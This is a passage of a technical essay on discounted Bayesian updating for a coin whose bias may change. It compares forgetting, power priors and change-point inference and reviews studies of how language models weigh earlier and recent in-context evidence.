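It doesn't rescue the claim that Beta(a, b) describes a fixed bias. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) extends work by Diaconis and Zabell to give a precise test. A shift from a prior to one of several possible posteriors can be represented as conditioning on something, perhaps something the agent can't put into words, if and only if the prior is a weighted average of those posteriors. Take the learner at Beta(76, 26) with λ = 0.9. A head would move it to Beta(69.4, 23.4) and a tail to Beta(68.4, 24.4). The only weights that give the right mean are 74.5% and 25.5%, and the average is then Beta(68.4, 23.4). This differs from the prior because its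 standard deviation is 4.5 percentage points rather than 4.3. The learner has become less certain, on average, without learning anything that would explain it. (Huttegger proves the theorem for countable sets of possibilities, but the half used here, that conditioning requires such an average, also holds for a continuous bias.) Huttegger takes such a failure as a sign, at least to a first approximation, that no learning event supports the shift and that it is irrational.

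*Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (2026) similarly warns against mixing two admissible views of the distribution of the data. In one, the distribution is unknown except for some structure, such as exchangeability. Someone who assumes a fixed but unknown bias can't also present discounted forecasts as the predictive distribution that follows from that assumption.

The reply also gives no reason to hold the prior in question. A learner that expects the coin to reverse its record might, after 75 heads in 100 tosses, give heads a probability of 26/102. Its predictions also multiply together to give a consistent probability for every sequence of tosses, so it too is coherent and is conditioning on a prior.

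### What the discounter's prior implies

Oddly, the discounter's prior gives every future toss the same probability of heads, given the tosses so far, whether it is the next one or the thousandth. *A probabilistic view on predictive constructions for Bayesian learning* (2022) shows that exponential smoothing has this property, which makes the data "conditionally identically distributed". Shrinking both counts has it too, because the learner's estimate stays the same on average under its own predictions.

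But under the learner's own predictions, its estimate p of the probability of heads must approach 0 or 1. Suppose the learning rate has settled at 0.1. Each toss then moves p by a tenth of the prediction error, so under those predictions the expected value of p(1 − p) falls by exactly 1% per toss, towards zero. A learner that now puts heads at 75% must therefore assign a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 to its estimate being between 1% and 99% a thousand tosses from now. Under this prior, the coin will eventually land the same way forever, which hardly anyone who chooses λ = 0.9 believes.

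With the same λ, a learner that restores a uniform baseline prior at each step and has long watched the 75% coin gives heads a 71% probability on the next toss. Its predictions imply a probability of only about 54% for the hundredth toss from now, and eventually 50%. They correspond to a prior in which the coin's bias wanders but tends to return to the middle, which is much easier to believe. Two versions of discounting that differ little on the next toss can thus correspond to opposite beliefs about the distant future.

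### An implicit model of movement

Masegosa and colleagues give discounting a more direct justification. Suppose the learner knows that the bias may have moved since the last toss but not how. It assumes only that its new distribution g should stay within some distance κ of the old posterior:

D(g‖old posterior) ≤ κ

Among all distributions that meet this condition, it chooses the one closest to an uninformative prior, meaning the one with the greatest entropy relative to that prior. The solution is stabilised forgetting towards the prior, and κ determines λ. Under this formulation, a constant discount factor is the most cautious response to a limited amount of unknown change, rather than just a rule of thumb.

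Masegosa and colleagues say that this choice ensures the learner won't underestimate its uncertainty, but that is true only if the limit on change is right. For a learner at Beta(76, 26) with a uniform alternative, λ = 0.9 corresponds to a limit of κ ≈ 0.003. A complete return to the uniform distribution has a divergence of about 42. Allowing even a 1% chance that someone has swapped the coin means mixing 1% of the uniform distribution into the old posterior, which exceeds the limit roughly a hundredfold. The implicit model behind λ = 0.9 therefore excludes the change that the discounter in our example has to cope with. The learner recovers anyway because it widens its distribution again at every toss.

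The model also makes the coin's assumed movement depend on how much the learner knows. Multiplying the counts by 0.9 widens Beta(76, 26) as much as a random movement of 1.4 percentage points would, but it widens Beta(7.5, 2.5) as much as a movement of about 4 points. Two people watching the same coin would have to attribute different amounts of movement to it because one of them had seen more tosses. The constraint is more naturally read as a statement about how far the learner trusts its old posterior than as a description of coins.

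### Discounting as the best compromise

Another justification, which goes back to Kulhavý and Zarrop, is the earlier result that stabilised forgetting is the best compromise between the old posterior p and a chosen alternative q. It doesn't mention movement at all, and the proof takes one line. Let r be p^λ × q^(1−λ), divided by the constant Z that makes it a probability distribution. Then for any g,

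λ D(g‖p) + (1 − λ) D(g‖q) = D(g‖r) − log Z

The last term doesn't depend on g, and D(g‖r) is zero only when g equals r.

However, the result depends on the order of the arguments in the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. If the learner minimises λ D(p‖g) + (1 − λ) D(q‖g) instead, the best compromise is the ordinary mixture λp + (1 − λ)q. With a uniform q, a change-point learner would use this mixture if it thought there was a 1 − λ chance that someone had just replaced the coin. Suppose a learner at Beta(76, 26) takes one forgetting step with λ = 0.9 and then sees ten tails, with no further forgetting. It now gives heads a probability of 67% under stabilised forgetting and 8% under the mixture. Both methods produce optimal compromises between the same two distributions with the same weights, so the theorem alone is not enough to choose between them.

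The matching theorem for power priors, which Masegosa and colleagues credit to a 2003 paper by Ibrahim, Chen and Sinha, has limits too. It requires a fixed λ, proper distributions at both extremes and divergences measured in the same direction as in the proof above. It also doesn't show how close the compromise comes to the truth. Suppose again that a statistician has 100 old tosses and ten new ones. She should ignore the old tosses if she knows that someone swapped the coin before the new ones, and count them in full if she knows that nobody did. The compromise makes sense only if she doesn't know which is the case, and she must then choose λ herself because the theorem doesn't determine it. Azizi and Quinn also set λ by hand in their simulations of waiting times, using 0.9 when the underlying rate moved slowly and 0.2 when it moved fast.

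### Models or predictions

The remaining disagreement is about how to judge a learning rule. Some hold that a rule should come from an explicit model of the world, because only a model can explain why last week's toss should count half as much as today's. Others judge a rule only by its predictions. Nassar and colleagues, who prefer not to assume a form for the change, point out that filtering methods require knowledge of how the hidden quantity moves, which learners rarely have.

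The running example gives the predictive side some support, even if the discounter's prior is strange. When 100 tosses of the 75% coin are followed by 100 of the 25% coin, the resulting sequence is typically millions of times as probable under the discounter's prior, with λ = 0.9, as under the fixed-bias model with a uniform prior.

By a rough calculation, though, a change-point learner that allows a 1% chance of a swap at each toss does about as well on average as the forgetting learner. Two hundred tosses would hardly distinguish the two, although the forgetting learner's predictions imply that the coin will eventually land the same way forever, and the change-point learner's imply that swaps will never stop. This difference is harmless if the learner only has to forecast the next toss, but it matters when someone uses the same beliefs to forecast far ahead, work out when the coin changed,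 or decide how much to stake on a long series of bets. Demanding an explicit model is reasonable for those purposes, but hard to justify for a learner that only predicts one step ahead and whose predictions somebody keeps checking.

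## How language models weigh old and new evidence

A language model, which predicts the next word of a text, can serve as the coin learner without further training. Someone lists toss results in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and reads the probability the model gives to "heads" as the next word. The numbers the model learned in training stay fixed, so any change in its prediction comes from the tosses in the prompt.

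Coins are useful here because the conjugate posterior gives an exact standard. For most questions people ask language models, nobody knows the correct posterior.

Unlike a learner that stores only totals, a language model has every toss in its prompt. In principle, it could use the whole list to find when the coin changed. If its predictions follow only the latest tosses, the reason is how it weighs the data, since the earlier tosses are still in the prompt.

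### Fitted discount factors

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, ran an experiment almost identical to our example. They listed 100 tosses in a prompt, the first 50 from a 75% coin and the last 50 from a 25% coin, and recorded the model's probability of heads along the way. For each of eight small models, they found the λ that brought the discounted Beta update closest to those probabilities. A static learner would have λ = 1. The last column converts their results to effective memory.

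| Model | Fitted λ | Effective memory (tosses) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, but most values in the table show a heavier discount than that. For tosses like these, a constant λ of about 0.88 gives the smallest average squared error, with a typical error of 16 percentage points in the chance of heads, compared with 26 points for static updating. A learner with λ = 0.31 would do worse than either, at 32 points, even though the coin changes. Two of the models are therefore close to the best constant λ, while the lowest values discount old evidence far too heavily for this task.

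At λ = 0.31, the latest toss carries 69% of the weight. This weighting is hard to distinguish from a tendency to repeat the last word, which a model could have without estimating anything.

The table includes three pairs of models in which one is an instruction-tuned version of the other, meaning it was trained further to follow requests. Tuning lowered λ in Gemma and Llama but raised it in Mistral. Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuned models generally discount more, but three pairs with mixed results are weak evidence for that.

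They also found that every model started out favouring heads, and that models without instruction tuning largely ignored a sentence stating the coin's bias. They conclude that the errors come mainly from poor priors and that the updating itself is sound. That conclusion is generous to the models, because anyone who thinks the coin's bias is fixed shouldn't discount earlier flips at all.

Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, extended the method to two other conjugate models. In one task, a loaded die switched its favoured face after 50 rolls. In the other, the mean of a series of normally distributed readings jumped from 2 to −2. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, each with and without instruction tuning. The fitted λ was below 1 in every case. They report that the tuned models discounted more, including Mistral, which was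 an exception in Gupta and colleagues' results. The λ values from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues raised the whole density to a power while Gupta and colleagues shrank the counts.

Zhang and colleagues call the models proficient discounted updaters because the gap between each model and its best-fitting filter was typically less than 13% of the total error. The rest was the filter's own distance from the truth. But that distance is large for any learner just after a change, so a gap that is a small share of the total error doesn't necessarily mean a close fit. Zhang and colleagues also didn't check whether a different rule, such as change-point inference, would have fitted better.

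### Conflicting results on attention

Attention is the part of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the current prediction. It might therefore help explain forgetting, but the evidence from the two papers conflicts. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between the total attention on a block of tosses and the quality of the model's estimate (0.02 for one block and −0.03 for the other). Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 in Llama-3.1-8B between attention to past rolls and the model's distance from its fitted filter, so more attention went with a closer fit. However, in their list of contributions, they describe attention and the quality of inference as decoupled.

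Differences in measurement may explain part of the conflict. Gupta and colleagues compared the model with a static posterior, while Zhang and colleagues compared it with a discounted filter over the successive steps of a task. In the second case, both quantities could change as the list gets longer, which would produce a strong correlation without one causing the other. Neither result shows that attention sets λ, and changing the attention directly would be a better test of whether it does.

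### How many tosses a belief is worth

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured evidence weight itself. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 397 billion parameters. A model first received 64 tosses, either as a record of every outcome or as a summary that gave only the numbers of heads and tails. It then received 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads. By varying the share of heads in both sets, the researchers could fit

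estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

and calculate

evidence weight = 16 × a/S

For a static learner with a uniform prior, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 64. A model that shrinks all its estimates towards the middle gets the same weight, because the shrinking affects a and S equally. The record and the summary contain the same sufficient statistics, so they should have the same weight.

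Li and colleagues asked for the estimate both as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses and as the probability of heads on the next toss. Someone who assumes a fixed bias would give the same answer to both questions. The table shows how much weight five of the larger models gave to 64 tosses.

| Model | Record, next 100 | Summary, next 100 | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
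| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 28 | 37 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across nine models, the 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when shown as a record and as 9 to 151 when shown as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

A weight below 64 can be reasonable, because a learner who suspects that the coin may change should count old tosses for less. But forgetting can't explain a weight of 151 for 64 tosses. The models with 8 to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it described 8 or 64. They seem to use the proportion of heads in the summary and largely ignore the number of tosses.

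A simpler comparison leads to the same conclusion. Li and colleagues chose cases where a model gave nearly the same estimate after a record as after a summary, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six models tested, the new tosses moved the estimate 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, they moved it 2.5 times as far after a record. In Qwen3-32B, they moved it about equally far in both cases, but only when the question was about the next toss.

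Even a line break changed how strongly Llama-3.1-8B's next-word prediction responded to new evidence. When the 16 new tosses were on their own line, the slope S of that response was 0.36, compared with about 0.20 for a static learner. When the same tosses continued the old line, the slope was zero.

The weights became nearly correct when models reasoned in writing before they answered. Three models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated the answer from the total, and 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67 in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer matched the wrong count. This is conjugate updating in text, with the totals in the prompt instead of in a stored posterior. It is also static updating, so a model that reasons this way about a coin that has changed would adapt as slowly as any other static learner, unless it also considers whether to leave out the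 old tosses.

Li and colleagues also tested three proprietary models by examining their replies. GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of a record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the summary and the record each a weight near 64. One can't tell from the replies whether those models worked out the counts before answering.

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead estimate the bias again for each prediction, from whatever text they attend to. To test this in Llama-3.1-8B, they hid the first 48 of 64 outcomes from everything that came after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 outcomes with the first 48 in view, so a running count could have survived, but the evidence weight fell from 14.4 to 4.2. In another experiment, they copied the model's internal state at the end of a long record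 into a short one, and the short record gained no weight. Both results fit the explanation, but neither rules out a count stored somewhere they didn't look.

When an AI system replaces a long history with a summary to save space, its current prediction may stay the same while its response to new evidence changes. Because the summary can make the system respond too strongly or too weakly, no single correction factor would fix the error.

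### Evidence of richer inference

Transformers can do more than discount old evidence. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of 30 input-output pairs. Each sequence followed one linear rule up to a change point between positions 10 and 20, and a different rule after it. The test used 5,000 sequences that all changed after position 12. The transformers that weren't given the change point made errors very close to those of a Bayesian forecaster that averages over every possible change point. Their errors jumped at the change, and they needed several observations to recover.

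Other networks received the position of the change in advance and did as well as a regression fitted only to data from the current rule. When the second rule was roughly the reverse of the first, they did better than the regression because they also used the old data to predict the new rule.

Dudley and colleagues also prove that a transformer can approximate this averaging. Their construction computes running totals of the data, then subtracts the total at a possible change point from the latest total to get the sufficient statistics for the data since that point. For the coin, the number of heads since toss 100 is the number so far minus the number at toss 100. A transformer can do this because the earlier tosses are still in its prompt.

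The proof shows that suitable networks exist, and the experiments show that training can produce networks that behave like them. But each training sequence contained exactly one change, in a known range of positions, so the networks could learn to rely on that pattern. A language model trained on ordinary text may not have learned the same procedure.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied the language model Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt contained 1,000 numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, followed by numbers from one with mean 700. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to 700, whereas the mean of a static learner's predictions would have reached only 392 after 300 new numbers. The spread of the model's predictions grew at the change and took about 300 tokens (units of text) to return to its usual level.

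The slow return looks like a learner that has noticed a change and is unsure what comes next, but constant discounting predicts it as well. If a share s of the discounted weight is on the new numbers, the estimated mean is 300 + 400s and the estimated variance is

100² + 400² × s(1 − s)

When the mean has covered 95% of the distance, the standard deviation is still 133, a third too high.

A second experiment is harder to explain by discounting. The distribution switched between the two means every 1,000 numbers, and the model adjusted faster with each switch. Discounting with a constant λ would produce the same speed every time, and a static learner would adjust more slowly as its history grew. The model may have learned that switches happen or reused what it had inferred about each distribution. Sarfati and colleagues regard this as early evidence.

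Other results suggest that pretrained models have trouble recognising that their current explanation is wrong. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, showed models a row of 16 positions, each labelled 0 or 1. Usually the labels were 0 below a threshold and 1 from there on. In some sequences they switched back to 0 near the end of the row, which no single threshold can explain. Random errors in a small share of the labels made the two cases harder to tell apart.

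After three positions had shown such anomalies, 14 versions of language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made only 9% to 43% of the shift in prediction that an exact Bayesian would make. A low prior for the more complex rule can't explain this, because a Bayesian with a prior of only 0.5% for it would make more than 80% of the shift. The language models responded as if the threshold had moved. Small transformers trained on this task matched the Bayesian predictions, so the weakness comes from what the language models learned, not from the transformer architecture.

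The task didn't involve a coin, but the error resembles that of a static learner that still assumes there is only one coin after a swap. If language models make the same error with coins, their quick adjustment to recent tosses doesn't necessarily mean they have inferred that the coin changed.

A model that strongly favors recent tosses in short lists may still adjust slowly in long ones. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey systems that choose actions using a record of earlier actions and rewards, without further training. They warn that evidence from before a change can dominate the first decisions after it, especially when feedback arrives late. Their survey covers methods and failure modes, so it doesn't establish how often language models fail this way. They also point out that a system that uses only recent evidence can look excellent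 if old conditions never return, as can one that keeps all its evidence if nothing changes.

### What a fitted λ cannot show

Any series of predictions has a best-fitting λ, even if the model that made them doesn't discount old evidence. A change-point learner shown the 100 tosses that Gupta and colleagues used would also get a fitted λ below 1, because it stops using the first 50 tosses once it detects the swap. The fit is good evidence against static updating, but it doesn't show which other rule the model follows.

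λ also need not be a stable property of a model. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gupta and colleagues found λ = 0.47. At that rate, 16 new tosses would reduce the weight of a record of 64 to almost nothing. In the record-and-summary experiments, however, the same model's next-word predictions gave the record a weight of 17 after 16 new tosses, which under constant discounting corresponds to a λ of about 0.96. Gupta and colleagues' prompt described the tosses in a sentence, while Li and colleagues' prompt listed them as letters and put the new ones on a separate line. When Li and colleagues wrote 100 tosses as a sentence, the model's predictions again depended far more on the last 50 than on the first 50. The layout of the prompt may therefore affect λ as much as the choice of model does.

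Constant discounting also implies that the remaining influence of a 16-toss record should be lower by about a third or more after 32 new tosses than after 16, whatever the value of λ. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 42% after 16 new tosses and 43% after 32. These figures are uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, so they cast doubt on constant discounting but don't refute it.

### Varying the history before the change

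A better test would vary the number of tosses before the swap and count how many tosses after it the model needs before its estimate crosses 50%. This delay grows in proportion to the number of earlier tosses under static updating, but soon levels off under constant discounting. The table gives the predictions for a swap from the 75% coin to the 25% coin, using expected counts and a uniform baseline prior. The change-point learner assumes a 1% chance of a swap before each toss.

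| Tosses before the swap | Static | λ = 0.98 | λ = 0.9 | Change-point learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 17 | 7 | about 12 |
| 100 | 100 | 31 | 7 | about 12 |
| 400 | 400 | 35 | 7 | about 12 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 35 | 7 | about 12 |

The experiment would easily identify a static learner, but the delay alone wouldn't distinguish discounting from change-point inference, because a discounting learner with a λ of about 0.94 also takes 12 tosses. A change-point learner that estimates the chance of a swap from the data would take longer after a long stable history, but going from 100 to 10,000 stable tosses would add only eight or nine tosses to the delay.

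A discounting learner starts to move its estimate at once, while a change-point learner hardly moves at first and then switches suddenly. Suppose a change-point learner has seen 100 tosses of the old coin, and the new coin repeats the pattern tail, tail, head, tail. Its estimate is still 58% after eight new tosses, but the next two tails bring it down to 38%. For a discounting learner with λ = 0.94, the same two tails would lower an estimate of 58% by only about 6 points. A head on the eleventh toss would send the change-point learner back to about 51%, so its estimate can fall and rise again a few times before it settles.

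Researchers would have to look for this switch in individual sequences, because it comes at a different toss in each one and an average over many sequences would be a smooth curve that looks much like discounting. They would also need to control for prompt length, for example by replacing some of the old tosses with unrelated text. Otherwise the longer prompt, rather than the extra evidence, could cause a longer delay.

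Li and colleagues have already run part of this test by varying the length of the record from 8 to 64 tosses. They found a different pattern in each of three models' next-word predictions after 16 new tosses. In Qwen3.8-27B, the record always counted as about a third of its length, as under a power prior with power 1/3. In Qwen3-8B, it counted as 3 to 7 tosses at every length, which suggests a short, fixed memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, its weight rose at first but hardly grew beyond 32 tosses, roughly as constant discounting at λ = 0.96 would predict. A history of 1,600 tosses would separate these patterns much more clearly. If they held at that length, Qwen3.8-27B would need more than 500 tosses of the new coin to reach 50%, and Llama-3.1-8B would need about 18.
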